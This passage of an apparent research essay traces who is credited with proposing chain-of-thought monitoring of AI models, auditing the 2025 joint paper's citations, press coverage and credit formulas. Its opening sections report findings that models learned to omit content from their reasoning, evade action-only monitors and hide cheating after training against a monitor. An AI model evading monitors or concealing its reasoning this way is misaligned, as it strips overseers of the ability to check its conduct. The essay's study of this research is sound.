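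The institute also told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when asked, and the report has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use. In simulated sandboxes, recent models also evaded a monitor more often than their predecessors. That monitor saw only their actions, so if anything the result makes their reasoning more valuable to read, and it does not show that reading it has stopped working. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical practice to have one AI review both the actions and the reasoning of another.

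In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a team that included Korbak and Pachocki looked for the causes by measuring how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase that control, which fits claim 4. Some architecture changes improve silent reasoning, which fits claim 5. But silent reasoning also improves as a model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in real text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers have tried to lower this number for as long as they have built language models.

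Most of the people who warned that readable reasoning could be lost did not single out models getting better at predicting text as a cause. Yudkowsky and Lanham's commenters worried about what developers reward, and Kokotajlo worried about vectors replacing text. A developer could avoid those dangers and still lose monitorability as its models improved at prediction. Korbak and colleagues came closest to identifying this cause. They wrote in their limitations section that fewer tasks would force models to write out their reasoning as they became capable of more complex reasoning in their activations.

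The researchers at OpenAI conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. They call their two measures imperfect, and some other evidence is more hopeful. In March 2026 OpenAI had reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that in open-weight models this control fell quickly with more training after pretraining. The November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control is hard to reconcile with this decline, unless the effect depends on the kind of training.

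Lost monitorability may also be recoverable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that substantially restored it in models that had lost it, including some whose reasoning had been compressed or trained against a monitor. The method rewards reasoning that carries information about the model's output. It doesn't use any monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. A strict rule against training on the chain of thought would still have forbidden this method, which makes the 2025 paper's reluctance to recommend such a rule look wiser.

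The new evidence has already led to another request to developers. On 5 December 2026, draganover asked all leading companies to publish, as OpenAI had, how their models' perplexity relates to the length of tasks the models can do without a chain of thought.

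## Which predecessors the paper cites and which it leaves out

Korbak and colleagues cite 43 works, but not the earliest known source of any of their six claims. Some of the missing works are by outsiders such as Tamera Lanham. Others are by the paper's own authors, so the omissions are hard to explain as an attempt to keep the credit for themselves.

### Checking the reference list

One can check whether the paper credits the source of a claim by looking for the earliest known source in the references, then reading the sentence that cites it or the closest work listed. Reading that sentence matters because a paper can cite a work for one of its findings and ignore another.

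The arXiv copy of the paper and a separate web conversion have the same 43 references. The counts below would need correcting if the July and December versions differed.

| Claim | Earliest known source | Does the paper cite it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can oversee a model by reading its reasoning | MIRI (2021), in part; Lanham's 2022 post, in full | No. It cites Lanham's 2023 study, for tests of faithfulness |
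| 2. An automated monitor can do the reading | Lanham's 2022 post (proposed); Naihin and colleagues (built) | No. It cites Baker and colleagues, for evidence that such a monitor catches more than one that sees only actions |
| 3. Hard tasks force reasoning into text | Roger's posts of 2022 and 2023 | No. It cites Li and colleagues, for the theorem that writing makes a transformer more powerful |
| 4. Training can make the text uninformative | Yudkowsky (June 2022), for detectors in general; Lanham's 2022 post, for written reasoning | No. It cites Baker and colleagues, for the effects of training pressure, and studies from 2020 and 2022, for drift |
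| 5. New architectures can remove the text | A reply in the comments on Lanham's 2022 post | No. It cites Hao and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues, for examples of such models |
| 6. Developers should measure, publish and weigh monitorability | Hobbhahn's plan (January 2025), for the general aim | No. It gives no earlier source for its recommendations |

The paper credits the discovery of chain of thought to three works from 2021 and 2022. Two paragraphs later it introduces CoT monitoring and defines a monitor without citing a source for the idea. That passage cites only the study in which Greenblatt and colleagues monitored code without reading any chain of thought, and it cites the study for what to do with a suspicious response, such as blocking it.

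The paper cites Lanham's 2023 study twice, first among several proposed tests of faithfulness and then for its editing test. Both citations are correct. A reader would learn from them that she had tested whether models' reasoning is faithful, but not that she had already proposed overseeing models by reading that reasoning.

The paper also cites OpenAI's o1 system card, but only as an example of a reasoning model. It doesn't mention that the card reports OpenAI's early test of CoT monitoring. The paper cites Wei and colleagues for discovering chain of thought but leaves out their remark that it offers a window into a model's behaviour.

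The joint paper could most easily have cited Naihin and colleagues in its passage on building better monitors. There it cites four works from 2024 and 2025 for the claim that prior work had mostly prompted less capable language models to act as monitors without giving them examples. Their AgentMonitor was also a prompted language model, though they gave it a few examples.

How much these gaps matter depends on what citations are for. In his foreword to Eugene Garfield's *Citation Indexing*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton said he thought citations had both a cognitive and a moral role. They show where knowledge came from and guide readers to it, and they meet a duty to openly credit the people whose ideas a writer used.

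Leaving out Naihin and colleagues is a failure of the first kind, since the paper doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether anyone had built such a monitor before 2024. It breaks the moral rule only if Korbak and colleagues used the work, and there is no sign that they did. Lanham's case is more serious because the paper uses her term "externalized reasoning" and several of its authors knew her or her work.

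### References that share an author with the paper

At least 26 of the paper's 43 references (60%) share an author with the paper, which has 41. Matching by surname alone would inflate this count, so it includes a reference only if the same person is named on both. For example, Xuezhi Wang, who co-wrote the 2022 paper that named chain of thought, is a different person from Jasmine Wang of the UK AI Security Institute, who is one of the 41.

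Ten of the other 17 references are general machine-learning research, such as the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Six more came from organisations that employed some of the authors: three from Anthropic or its staff, and one each from OpenAI, METR and the UK institute (jointly with its American counterpart). The last is from Transluce, a research group with nobody on the author list, and introduces a tool for studying AI transcripts.

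These numbers might suggest a closed circle of people citing each other. But the overlap depends heavily on how many people signed the paper, as one can see by shortening the author list and leaving the references alone:

| Authors counted | References that share an author | Share of the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and Balesni | 4 | 9% |
| The two first and three senior authors | 10 | 23% |
| All 41 | 26 | 60% |

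If the two first authors had published the same text alone, it would have seemed to cite mostly other people. The 36 authors in the alphabetical block add 16 references to the overlap between the paper's authors and those it cites, whether or not any of them suggested a citation. They include many of the people who had published on this subject. Ethan Perez is an author on six of the cited works, and 31 of the 41 authors are on at least one.

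The count therefore can't establish favouritism. That would require comparing the paper's citations with those a well-informed outsider would have chosen, and many of the outsider's choices would probably also be works by people on the author list. The count does show that few of the people whose earlier work the paper relies on could have read it as outsiders.

The omissions are a better test. If the authors had favoured their own work, one would expect them to leave out outsiders and cite themselves. They did leave out Lanham's post, Naihin and colleagues, Yudkowsky, MIRI and Ought. But they also left out the following works by people on the author list:

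- Roger's 2023 post, which made nearly the whole argument for claim 3
- the 2023 paper by Roger and Greenblatt on models that hide their reasoning
- the 2021 paper in which Hendrycks and colleagues called for models that are easier to monitor
- Hobbhahn's January 2025 plan
- *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors

The paper cites no work by ten of its authors, including Hendrycks and Kokotajlo. A reference list meant to promote the authors would hardly have left those two out.

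### Why the earlier works are missing

#### Brevity and haste

The paper is short and has no section on related work, which explains why it doesn't cover the history of the idea, but not why it doesn't cite Lanham's post. Korbak and colleagues cite four documents just to show what they mean by reasoning models, and citing the post would have taken one more line.

Haste is a more plausible explanation for the omissions. The authors thought the opportunity to monitor chains of thought might not last, and at least one entry in the reference list looks careless. It dates the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card to October 2024, though Anthropic released that model in February 2025. But they also cited a study by Emmons and colleagues that appeared in the same month as their own paper, so they were still adding newly published sources late on.

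#### Ignorance

At least three of the paper's authors knew about Lanham's proposal. Hubinger and Evans had discussed it with her, and Roger had responded to it in his 2023 post.

Her post was also fairly visible. On Lanham's profile, it has 130 points and 23 comments, compared with 109 points and 13 comments for her 2023 post about measuring faithfulness. Other people discussed the idea by name. For example, *You won't solve alignment without agent foundations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, singles out "Externalized reasoning oversight" for detailed analysis.

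None of this proves that Korbak or Balesni, the two first authors, had read her post. They probably compiled most of the reference list, and an author who only approved the final text might not have checked it for gaps. But even if neither of them knew of the post, either nobody who did know of it pointed out its absence, or someone did and the citation was never added.

The 2025 paper most likely leaves out Naihin and colleagues because its 41 co-authors didn't know their work. The only visible link between the two groups is David Bau, who co-wrote the AgentMonitor paper and later co-wrote a review of interpretability research with 28 others, including Joseph Bloom and Neel Nanda, who are both among the 41. The 2025 paper cites that review, but people can co-write a paper with that many others without discussing each other's earlier work.

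The paper doesn't cite a 2023 post by Roger, one of its own authors. He knew about the post, and modesty can't explain the omission, since the paper cites five other works he co-wrote.

#### A rule against forum posts

Academics often hesitate to cite forum posts because nobody has formally reviewed them and their writers can change them later. If Korbak and colleagues had followed a strict rule against citing such posts, it would have excluded Lanham's proposal, Roger's hypotheses and the comments with early versions of claims 4 and 5.

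The joint paper does not cite only formal papers. It cites a March 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, which reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognises when researchers are testing it. Nine of the paper's 43 references are neither preprints nor conference or journal papers. They include the forum post, a personal essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and several pages on organisations' websites. The paper's authors were also familiar with such forums, since they published a post of their own on LessWrong.

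They might have followed a looser rule, citing informal work for its findings but not for its arguments. The Alignment Forum post reports an experiment, while Lanham's post only proposed some. But they cite Amodei's essay for its argument that many risks from AI would be easier to deal with if people could understand how AI systems work inside. And no rule about forums explains why they don't cite the papers by Naihin and colleagues and by Roger and Greenblatt, which are both on arXiv.

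A single reference list can't show whether leaving out Lanham's post was unusual, because that depends on how often other alignment papers cite forum posts. If a field develops many of its ideas on forums but cites mostly papers, its citations will tend to make those ideas look newer than they are.

#### Citing evidence instead of history

Most of the omissions make sense if the authors chose references to support statements about current AI systems. Of the 43 references, 32 date from 2024 or 2025. Most of the missing works are older and have no results from reasoning models. Baker and colleagues' study was therefore better evidence than AgentMonitor that monitoring would work on the models of 2025.

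In their LessWrong announcement, Korbak and his co-authors gave a very short history with a similar gap. They made the same point about luck that Korbak made in his talk, but did not mention the people who had already been working out how to use readable thoughts for oversight.

This explanation doesn't fully excuse the omission, because the paper credits the people who discovered chain of thought with a citation but doesn't do the same for those who first proposed monitoring it.

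### Obliteration by incorporation

Perhaps the authors thought the idea of reading a model's reasoning was too well known to need a source. Merton called this *obliteration by incorporation*, where an idea, method or finding becomes part of accepted knowledge and people stop citing where it came from. He introduced the term in the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*.

In his foreword to Garfield's book, Merton explained how an idea's originator can lose credit without anyone behaving badly. Researchers who know where the idea came from assume their readers know too, and leave the source out so as not to insult them. Readers who don't know the source credit whoever introduced them to the idea, and repeat that mistake when they pass it on.

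Claim 1 is the best candidate. Many safety proposals already relied on a broad version of it by 2021, and the 2025 paper cites no source for it. If its authors had been hearing the claim for years, they may not have thought of it as any particular person's proposal.

But the paper also cites a source for the transformer, which practically every AI researcher knows, so being well known does not alone explain why an idea goes uncited. Claim 1 seems to differ because no single famous work ever became its standard source.

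Merton's foreword reports an argument that leads to the same conclusion. Garfield and two colleagues had suggested that the sources of important ideas are usually highly cited at some point, even if people later stop naming them. On this view, a source has to become prominent before incorporation can obliterate it. There is no sign that researchers ever routinely cited Lanham's post, so "obliteration" poorly describes what happened to her version of claims 1 and 2.

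Merton himself may have applied the concept too quickly. He suggested that obliteration by incorporation explained why his early work on the focus group, a kind of group interview, got little attention. Morgan (2021) found that citations to that work did not follow the expected pattern and looked more like those of a "sleeping" source that later researchers reawaken. The concept did fit the works that reintroduced focus groups to social science, because many researchers now use the method without citing any of its literature.

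Lanham's post may become a sleeping source too, if researchers who find it late begin to cite it. Merton also suggested looking for uncited influence in the text itself, such as in terminology distinctive to a source. "Externalized reasoning" is a trace of this kind, but readers who don't already know the term is Lanham's won't recognize her influence from it.

### The palimpsestic syndrome

A palimpsest is a manuscript from which someone has scraped the old text to write a new one. Merton used the image in *On the Shoulders of Giants*, his 1965 book about the saying "If I have seen farther it is by standing on the shoulders of giants". According to Geary's *On ‘On the Shoulders of Giants’*, Merton showed that Bernard of Chartres coined the saying in the 12th century, though people usually credit it to Isaac Newton.

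Merton used the term *palimpsestic syndrome* for the habit of crediting an idea to the writer in whose work one first read it, who is often its most recent user. Michael Dirda, in his essay *On the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Merton's explanation that when people pass on ideas, "each succeeding repetition tends to erase all but one antecedent version".

The 2025 paper's treatment of claim 4 could easily have this effect. Korbak and colleagues cite only the later experiment by Baker and colleagues for the warning, not Yudkowsky or Lanham. They cite that study six times, twice as often as any other work, and four of those citations concern either the harm training can do or the value of monitoring.

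The older version still came up in the LessWrong discussion. When a reader asked whether training chains of thought to look nice was really a big concern, someone replied that it would lead to disaster in the long run. To explain why, they linked to OpenAI's account of the March 2025 study and a July 2022 report on the "training game". The paper cites the March 2025 study but not the 2022 report.

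Citing Baker and colleagues here was reasonable, because they had shown experimentally what others had only predicted, and an experiment supports a factual statement better than a forecast does. But the citation doesn't establish who thought of the danger first. A newcomer who followed the references would probably conclude that the warning dated from 2025, and might then credit it to Baker's group or to the joint paper itself.

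Claim 2 carries a similar risk, although Baker and colleagues deserve more credit for it because they took measurements and named the method. One sentence crediting Lanham's 2022 post with the proposal and the warning would have reduced the risk for both claims.

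## Whom the press and later research credit

Journalists who covered the 2025 paper credited it mostly to large companies and famous people. Later researchers have tended to credit the paper itself and the March 2025 study by Baker and colleagues. Both journalists and researchers gave very little credit to Lanham's proposal and the AgentMonitor paper, although the joint paper's prominence prompted Hase and Potts to write a history that credits these two earlier works.

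### The July 2025 coverage

VentureBeat covered the paper the day it came out. Fortune followed a week later with Nolan's (2025) *Researchers from top AI labs including Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic warn …*, and Al-Sibai wrote about the paper for Futurism. The three articles differed in whom they presented as issuing the warning and whom they named.

| Article | Who issued the warning | Authors named | Endorsers named |
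|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | "Scientists from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta" | Baker, Pachocki | Bowman, Hinton, Schulman, Sutskever |
| Nolan, Fortune | "A group of 40 AI researchers", including some from the same four companies | Hendrycks | Hinton, Sutskever |
| Al-Sibai, Futurism | "Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Meta" | Baker, Hendrycks, Legg | Hinton, Sutskever |

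The three articles together name all four endorsers but only four of the 41 authors. None names Korbak or Balesni, the two first authors.

By focusing on companies, all of the articles also left out the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, where the first authors worked. Eighteen of the 41 authors worked at none of the four companies that VentureBeat and Nolan listed, though Al-Sibai described the researchers as spread across four companies.

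VentureBeat called Baker the "lead author", but he was one of three senior authors, and Korbak later described him as an adviser. The mistake is understandable because Baker had posted about the paper on social media and given TechCrunch an interview, so reporters had plenty of his remarks to quote. In one post he thanked the people he had worked closely with, but VentureBeat replaced part of that sentence with "[fellow researchers]". The missing words probably named his colleagues, in which case the edit removed the only passage in the article that would have credited them.

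#### Did the companies endorse it?

None of the three articles mentions the disclaimer in which Korbak and colleagues separated their own views from those of their institutions. VentureBeat went furthest in attributing the position to the companies, calling Anthropic "one of the companies backing the collaboration" and describing the companies' "unified stance". Nolan was more careful and referred only to researchers "from" the companies.

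Other coverage varied in the same way. In the headline of Crouse's TechRepublic article, *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (2025), the companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind "explain why" monitoring matters. Tech.co's *Big Tech Researchers Issue Strict Warning About How AI Thinks* credited employees. McGill University's *Expert: Concerns about transparency in AI models* (2025), a notice offering journalists an expert to interview, referred to a "coalition" and its "signatories", as if the paper were an open letter.

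In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, that "we joined a position paper with a number of other labs". It added that, "in accord with these concerns", it had put no direct optimisation pressure on the models' chains of thought. So the journalists who implied that OpenAI supported the paper were nearly right, though they lacked this evidence at the time. The model card doesn't show that the other companies endorsed the paper. It is also weak evidence of the paper's influence, since OpenAI had already announced a similar policy for o1 in 2024, and had probably trained much of the new models before July.

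#### What the articles left out

None of the three articles names anyone who had proposed CoT monitoring earlier. Crouse wrote that the position paper "proposes" monitorability as a way to watch over AI models, which implies that the idea was new.

VentureBeat printed a clue that the argument predated the paper. It quoted a post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, saying that the potential of faithful, interpretable chains of thought had "significantly influenced the design of our reasoning models, starting with o1-preview". OpenAI had released o1-preview ten months before the paper. This suggests that people at OpenAI had been thinking about readable reasoning for some time, but VentureBeat didn't pursue the point.

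VentureBeat also set the paper against what it called "competing research" from Anthropic, in which researchers gave models hints about the right answers and checked whether the models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. VentureBeat was right that this is a reason for caution about monitoring. But four of the study's authors (Joe Benton, Vlad Mikulik, Ethan Perez and Fabien Roger) also co-wrote the joint paper, and two more, Samuel Bowman and John Schulman, had endorsed it. Presenting the two works as rivals hid how much of the joint paper's argument, including its reasons for doubt, came from its authors' own earlier research.

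Journalists had reasons for these choices. A general reader recognises OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton but has probably never heard of Apollo Research. The agreement between rival companies was also more newsworthy than the history of the idea, which the paper didn't include. But the articles give readers no way to find the people who worked out the idea of CoT monitoring.

### A question on Hacker News

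The paper also came up on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A user called rdtsc was confused about what 40 authors could have contributed. To rdtsc, the paper seemed to suggest monitoring the chain of thought for safety. The user asked whether that was the novelty, and whether one person had come up with the idea while the others merely agreed to it.

A user called ctoth replied that monitoring was "already standard practice" and that the core finding was about training. ctoth credited the joint paper with providing empirical evidence that models trained not to have "bad thoughts" learn to hide their cheating. But the joint paper contains no experiments, and Baker and colleagues had produced that evidence four months earlier.

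The same reply described researchers from competing labs and government institutes as "jointly committing" not to train away bad thoughts, but Kokotajlo pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that nobody had committed to anything.

ctoth also compared the paper to a medical consensus statement warning that a common treatment kills patients. The comparison is a good one, and better than the rest of the reply. A panel of doctors can do something valuable by agreeing in public on what the trials show, but it doesn't get credit for running the trials.

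ctoth credited the July paper with the March study's results. VentureBeat made nearly the reverse mistake by naming the leader of the March study as lead author of the July paper. The Hacker News submission linked to a VentureBeat article, so some readers may have seen both mistakes. Baker loses little credit from the confusion because he worked on both papers. Four of his co-authors on the March study do lose credit because they are not on the joint paper: Joost Huizinga, Leo Gao, Zehao Dou and Melody Guan.

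Another user, the8472, responded that the core finding had already been predicted and that there were "previous papers". The8472 linked to an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter and to the March study, but didn't mention that the study's experiments were the ones ctoth had described. Turn_Trout then objected to giving too much credit for predictions. Turn_Trout agreed that people had predicted the problem, and well before the newsletter did, but pointed out that many other fears about AI alignment had not come true. Turn_Trout argued that it had therefore not been obvious in advance whether models would learn to hide their reasoning, or how badly.

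That objection also applies to Yudkowsky and Lanham, though nobody in the exchange named them. Someone who publishes many warnings will sometimes be right, and it takes an experiment to show which warnings to take seriously. But Lanham gave her warning as a specific problem with a method she was proposing, rather than as one guess among many, and Baker and colleagues later found that problem.

In this thread, an interested reader writing soon after publication defended the paper's importance with another paper's results, and the long author list led someone to ask whose idea it was. One thread isn't enough to tell how often people make ctoth's mistake.

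### Whom later researchers cite

Reference lists are a better guide than news articles to how researchers assign credit. Three documents written for different readers allow a small comparison. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) set out a research agenda for arguing that a model is safe because someone monitors its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum wrote its January 2026 brief for the industry. Davies and Bearman (2026) wrote *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* for policymakers and AI companies, on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

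All three documents cite Baker and colleagues and the joint paper, but not Lanham's 2022 post or the AgentMonitor paper by Naihin and colleagues. Three documents are too few to estimate how often the field as a whole cites each work.

Schulz's list is the most informative because it includes old and informal work: a 2019 forum post by Paul Christiano, a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, and an August 2022 LessWrong post about hidden messages in chains of thought. Lanham's proposal appeared on the same site that month, so its age and format would not have excluded it from the list. Schulz cites Lanham's 2023 study of faithfulness, as do Davies and Bearman, but they mention her only as someone who tested written reasoning, as do the joint paper's own references.

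#### What they credit each source with

Eight other papers, found by searching arXiv for work on CoT monitoring, show how researchers word the credit. This sample can't show how common each wording is, because it includes only papers in which a relevant citation was visible.

Some later papers credit the joint paper with the proposal. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tests how well one model can find errors in another's reasoning, says the method "has been proposed" for overseeing AI systems and cites Korbak and colleagues. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) credits them more specifically with the argument that monitorability is useful and that people have it by good fortune. *OwlSight* (2026), which presents a new monitor, lists the joint paper in its references with all 41 authors' names.

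Baker and colleagues get more of the credit for the method and for identifying the danger of training against it. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites them for "a new form of misbehavior monitor", although AgentMonitor had appeared two years earlier. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites them and a July 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues for the concept of monitorability. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites them for showing that models trained against a monitor learn to evade it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also lists their study in its references.

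Lanham's term "externalised reasoning" is still in use, and appears in the title of *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026). The paper cites her 2023 study as well as Baker and colleagues, and its method resembles her idea of making models depend more on what they write.

This division of credit is reasonable for the March study, which supplied a name and strong evidence. It is less reasonable to credit the joint paper with proposing the method, which the paper never claims to have done. Merton's palimpsestic syndrome begins this way, when a writer who needs a source for the sentence "researchers have proposed CoT monitoring" naturally chooses a recent paper that explains the idea well.

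Documents for a wider audience sometimes name nobody. In September 2025, Delaney, Guest and Araujo published another IAPS report, *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In its executive summary, they told policymakers that "researchers" had found models cheating on a software task after writing that they would "fudge" a test. In December, OpenAI opened its announcement of new monitorability evaluations by calling monitoring "one promising approach", without saying whose approach it was. Few readers of such documents expect a history, but the documents probably reach more people than the papers behind them.

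#### Credit moves on from the joint paper too

Researchers have begun to credit parts of the joint paper's argument to newer sources. *Reward Misspecification* cites a 2026 essay by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan for latent reasoning in its list of threats to monitorability. The joint paper, which Shah and Dragan co-wrote, had described the same threat a year earlier. *Reward Misspecification* also cites a separate 2025 work by Drori and colleagues for the worry that one set of weights produces both the reasoning and the answer, though the joint paper discusses that worry too.

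Davies and Bearman list 15 ways CoT monitoring can fail and cite a source for each, but none of those sources is the joint paper. For the danger that companies will abandon readable reasoning to save money, they cite their own institute's earlier report, published two months after the joint paper.

They instead cite the joint paper for general statements about why monitoring is valuable and how companies might coordinate to protect it. They also cite it, along with the Frontier Model Forum's brief, as evidence that most leading developers seem to think monitorability is important. The brief is better evidence for this because the Forum represents the companies.

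The joint paper doesn't get credit for everything in it. For specific technical claims, researchers often credit whoever studied the problem most recently or in most detail. As a result, Lanham, Naihin and their colleagues get less credit, and in time the joint paper's 41 authors may too.

#### Mistakes in the references

The Frontier Model Forum's brief correctly cites the March study by Baker and colleagues, but the link appears to go to the joint paper, which has Baker's name near the end of its author list.

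*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites the March study with the right title and link but the wrong authors. Its entry keeps the first three names, Baker, Huizinga and Gao, and drops the other six. In place of Dou and Guan it lists Jan Leike and John Schulman, two better-known researchers who had worked at OpenAI but not on this study. The error probably came from careless or automated preparation of the references.

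### The Matthew effect

In 1968 Merton, who also described obliteration by incorporation, named this pattern the *Matthew effect*, in which well-known scientists tend to receive more credit than lesser-known ones for similar work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much are given more. Merton described two main forms. Readers credit the more famous scientist when scientists of unequal fame write a paper together, and also when they make the same discovery separately.

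Merton based much of this on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. He later acknowledged that he had used so much of her material that the paper should have appeared under both their names.

The July 2025 coverage fits the first form well. Articles were more likely to name the paper's endorsers than its authors, and two endorsers, Hinton and Sutskever, appear in all three. Among the authors, reporters picked out a cofounder of DeepMind, OpenAI's chief scientist and an adviser to Elon Musk's AI company. Baker is the exception, and he had made himself available to the press.

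Academic citation protects only Korbak from this form of the effect, because researchers write "Korbak et al." however famous the other authors are. The short citation omits Hinton and Sutskever, but it also omits Balesni, who has an equal claim to first authorship but is listed second. Newspapers left him out too, because he was not famous enough.

The second form would explain why researchers cite the joint paper for a proposal that Lanham had made first. She was new to the field when she wrote her post, and the joint paper carried the names of people from every leading AI company. But the citations could also have other causes. The joint paper is more recent, deals with reasoning models and has the term researchers usually search for in its title. Baker and colleagues had much stronger evidence than Naihin and colleagues, so a researcher who had never heard of any of them might still prefer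 Baker's March study.

Schulz's references don't settle the matter either. Schulz cited a little-known August 2022 post on hidden messages but not Lanham's post on oversight from the same month. Schulz may have thought the joint paper was enough of a source on oversight, or may never have come across Lanham's post.

One way to isolate the effect of fame would be to compare the joint paper with position papers of similar age and content by less prominent authors, and see which ones researchers cite for the same claim. Monthly citation counts for Lanham and AgentMonitor would help answer a different question, whether the joint paper took readers away from them.

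### Did the paper lead readers to its predecessors?

Merton thought the Matthew effect could be useful as well as unfair, because a famous name draws attention to work that readers might otherwise miss. The joint paper cites the March study by Baker and colleagues, and later researchers often cite the two together, so there is no sign that the joint paper replaced the earlier study. It does not cite Lanham's proposal or AgentMonitor, so it could not bring them the same attention.

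Whether the joint paper displaced those two depends on how much credit they had before it. On LessWrong, its announcement was only modestly more popular than Lanham's post, with 166 points about three months after it appeared, compared with 130. Votes are a rough measure, and a post from 2022 has had longer to collect them. Still, the community in which Lanham published her idea did notice it. The difference is much larger outside the forum, where the joint paper became a standard reference and her post did not. Her post was probably little cited there even before July 2025, because someone looking for a paper to cite would have found her study of faithfulness more easily than her proposal.

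The joint paper did lead some readers back to earlier work indirectly, by making them curious. Hase and Potts wrote their history partly because the paper's sudden appearance puzzled them. Similar puzzlement prompted rdtsc's question on Hacker News, and the answers eventually included a link to the March study. On LessWrong, Jacob Hilton responded to the joint paper by finding older statements about supervising a model's reasoning. A less publicized paper by two authors might not have prompted any of this.

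A few readers have taken an interest in the argument's origins, but this has not yet changed what others cite. Davies and Bearman updated their report with developments through October 2026, months after Hase and Potts had published their history, adding evidence from three companies and a recent architecture paper. Their bibliography includes three 2023 works on unfaithful and hidden reasoning, one of them by Lanham and colleagues, but still omits Lanham's proposal and AgentMonitor.

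## What formulas for dividing credit give in this case

Researchers have devised many formulas for dividing credit, partly so that evaluators don't have to rely on impressions or fame. Most divide the credit for one paper among its authors, so they give none to Tamera Lanham or anyone else who didn't co-write the 2025 paper. Formulas from game theory can include her, but someone first has to estimate what would have happened without her.

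### Dividing the paper among its authors

Many publication counts give every author credit for a whole paper, so this one would be counted 41 times. *Fractional counting* divides a single credit equally, so each author gets 1/41, or 2.4%. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued for this in 1981. According to *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, he wanted equal shares "in the absence of evidence to the contrary".

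Nobody has published such evidence about the 36 authors in the alphabetical block, so equal shares are a sensible default among them. But the paper names Korbak and Balesni as first authors, and if they wrote most of it, an equal share of 2.4% each is far too little.

Hagen (2008), in *Harmonic Allocation of Authorship Credit*, recommended using the order of the names. In *harmonic counting*, the second author gets half as much as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. The author in place k of a paper with N authors gets

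share = (1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For 41 authors, the sum in the second bracket is about 4.30. Korbak therefore gets 1 ÷ 4.30, or 23.2%, and Balesni gets 11.6%. Elizabeth Barnes, in third place, gets 7.7%, while Bowen Baker, a senior author in 39th place, gets 0.6%.

These figures are meaningless because the formula assumes that people earlier in the list contributed more. Hagen thought this was true of the papers he studied, where he found no sign of alphabetical ordering. In the 2025 paper, Barnes gets almost 13 times as much as Wojciech Zaremba only because of their surnames. Fabien Roger, who had published nearly the whole argument for claim 3 two years earlier, is listed 32nd and gets 0.7%. Balesni gets half of Korbak's share although the paper credits them equally, and the three senior authors get less than anyone else.

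*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports that alphabetical order is common in mathematics, economics and high-energy physics, so an evaluator might check for it before applying a formula. But a program that checked the 2025 paper's whole author list would classify it as not alphabetical, because Korbak comes before Balesni, and would mistakenly treat Barnes's place as a rank.

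Hagen's method can allow for equal authors by pooling their shares and dividing the total equally. Korbak and Balesni then get 17.4% each. Treating the alphabetical block the same way gives each of its members 1.8%. The senior authors still get 0.6% each, a third as much as a member of the alphabetical block who may have only read the paper and agreed with it.

Angelakis (2026), in *The α-Index*, proposed a formula that initially allots 67% of the credit to first authors, 10% to middle authors and 23% to senior authors. It then divides the senior authors' portion by the number of middle authors and gives the middle authors the remainder. With 36 middle authors, this penalty cuts Baker's share from 7.7% to 0.2%.

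Angelakis added the penalty because he thinks senior authors should keep people who contributed too little off the list. But the 2025 paper needed a long list of names to show that researchers at rival companies agreed, so the formula would penalize its senior authors for including names that served the paper's purpose. Angelakis also warns that the percentages are value judgements and that the formula must be adapted for alphabetical lists.

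The table compares these methods with two others from the 2015 review. In arithmetic counting, shares fall by the same amount from each author to the next. In geometric counting, each author gets half as much as the one before.

| Method | Korbak | Balesni | Barnes | Roger | Baker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Arithmetic | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
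| Harmonic | 23.2% | 11.6% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Harmonic, with equal authors pooled | 17.4% | 17.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Geometric | 50.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Angelakis, without the penalty | 33.5% | 33.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| Angelakis, with the penalty | 33.5% | 33.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

These methods use no information about what the five people did beyond what the author list shows. Some other methods in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) depend on authors' past publications or citations. Those methods would give more credit to well-known scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, whatever they had contributed to this paper.

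### Inferring credit from later citations

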